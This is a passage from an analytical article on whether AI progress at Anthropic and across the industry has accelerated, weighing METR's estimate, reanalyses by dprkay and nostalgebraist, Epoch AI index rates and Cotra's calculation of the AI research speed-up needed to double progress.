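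dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reached a similar but weaker conclusion after having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, raised the ratio to 1.69. On this reading, there was a jump and the pace also rose, but by less than 1.9 times.

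Mixing models of different sizes complicates the comparison. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's line for the smaller ones rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos line. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones at that rate for long. They may be catching up by learning from the larger models' outputs, which would make their recent pace temporary. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large, so the apparent changes could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

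*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests one reason a jump might not repeat. Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If its training compute was above Anthropic's usual trend, progress could slow again as compute returned to that trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the overall acceleration. dprkay points out that one model might still have been unusually large.

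### Different companies, different dates

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that continued after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's own frontier did not accelerate until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, at different times, and whichever was moving faster defined the industry's frontier, so the industry as a whole did not double its pace twice.

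Epoch AI's public scores broadly support this. Dividing gains by elapsed time gives:

| Developer | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
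| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

OpenAI's pace barely changed in late 2025, while Anthropic's rose by a factor of about 1.7. That fits METR's finding of a smaller acceleration across all developers. Anthropic's speed-up appears on an index that the company doesn't control and that includes no internal models.

These rates are sensitive to their end points. Anthropic set no new ECI record between Fable 5 in June and the end of the data in August. Spreading the same gain over the time to the end of August lowers Anthropic's recent pace from 22 to 17 points a year, only 1.3 times its earlier pace. Fable 5.2's score in November brought the average since September 2025 back up to about 24 points a year.

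### What caused the acceleration

METR used scores to estimate that the pace roughly doubled, but its view of the cause is a judgement. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this substantially uncertain. If the contributions simply add up, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase implied by the ratio of 1.9, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

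Anthropic redacted evidence that included key measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

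Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If *g* is the logarithmic growth rate of physical compute and *e* is that of efficiency, doubling the growth of effective compute without changing *g* requires

new efficiency growth = 2(*g* + *e*) − *g* = *g* + 2*e*

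If compute had been growing half as fast as efficiency, efficiency growth would have to rise 2.5-fold. If the two had been growing equally fast, it would have to triple. Researchers also need computers for experiments, so Cotra assumes their work would have to speed up by the square of that increase. Using a range of 2 to 3 for the increase, she gets a speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

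The agreement is interesting but weak evidence, because staff may misjudge how much AI helps them and Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If AI caused only part of it, the required speed-up would be much smaller.

The cause matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for forecasts. Cotra describes one threshold as requiring both a doubling of the pace and a plausible link to AI automating research. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company said only that it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

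nostalgebraist proposes a different cause, that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did. This would explain why the two companies' bends look alike, and nobody credits AI research assistants for OpenAI's bend in 2024. Some of the testimony in METR's report also points away from AI. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers it quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor, and that another preferred an explanation described only as a redacted non-AI factor.

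Later models should help distinguish these causes. A late expansion of reinforcement learning would raise the pace once, and the effect should fade when that training takes up a large share of compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown for the industry in 2026 or 2027. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, Anthropic's trend should instead steepen again. A pace that stayed at the new level would be harder to interpret, because Cotra expects that even sustaining it will require more and more help from AI.
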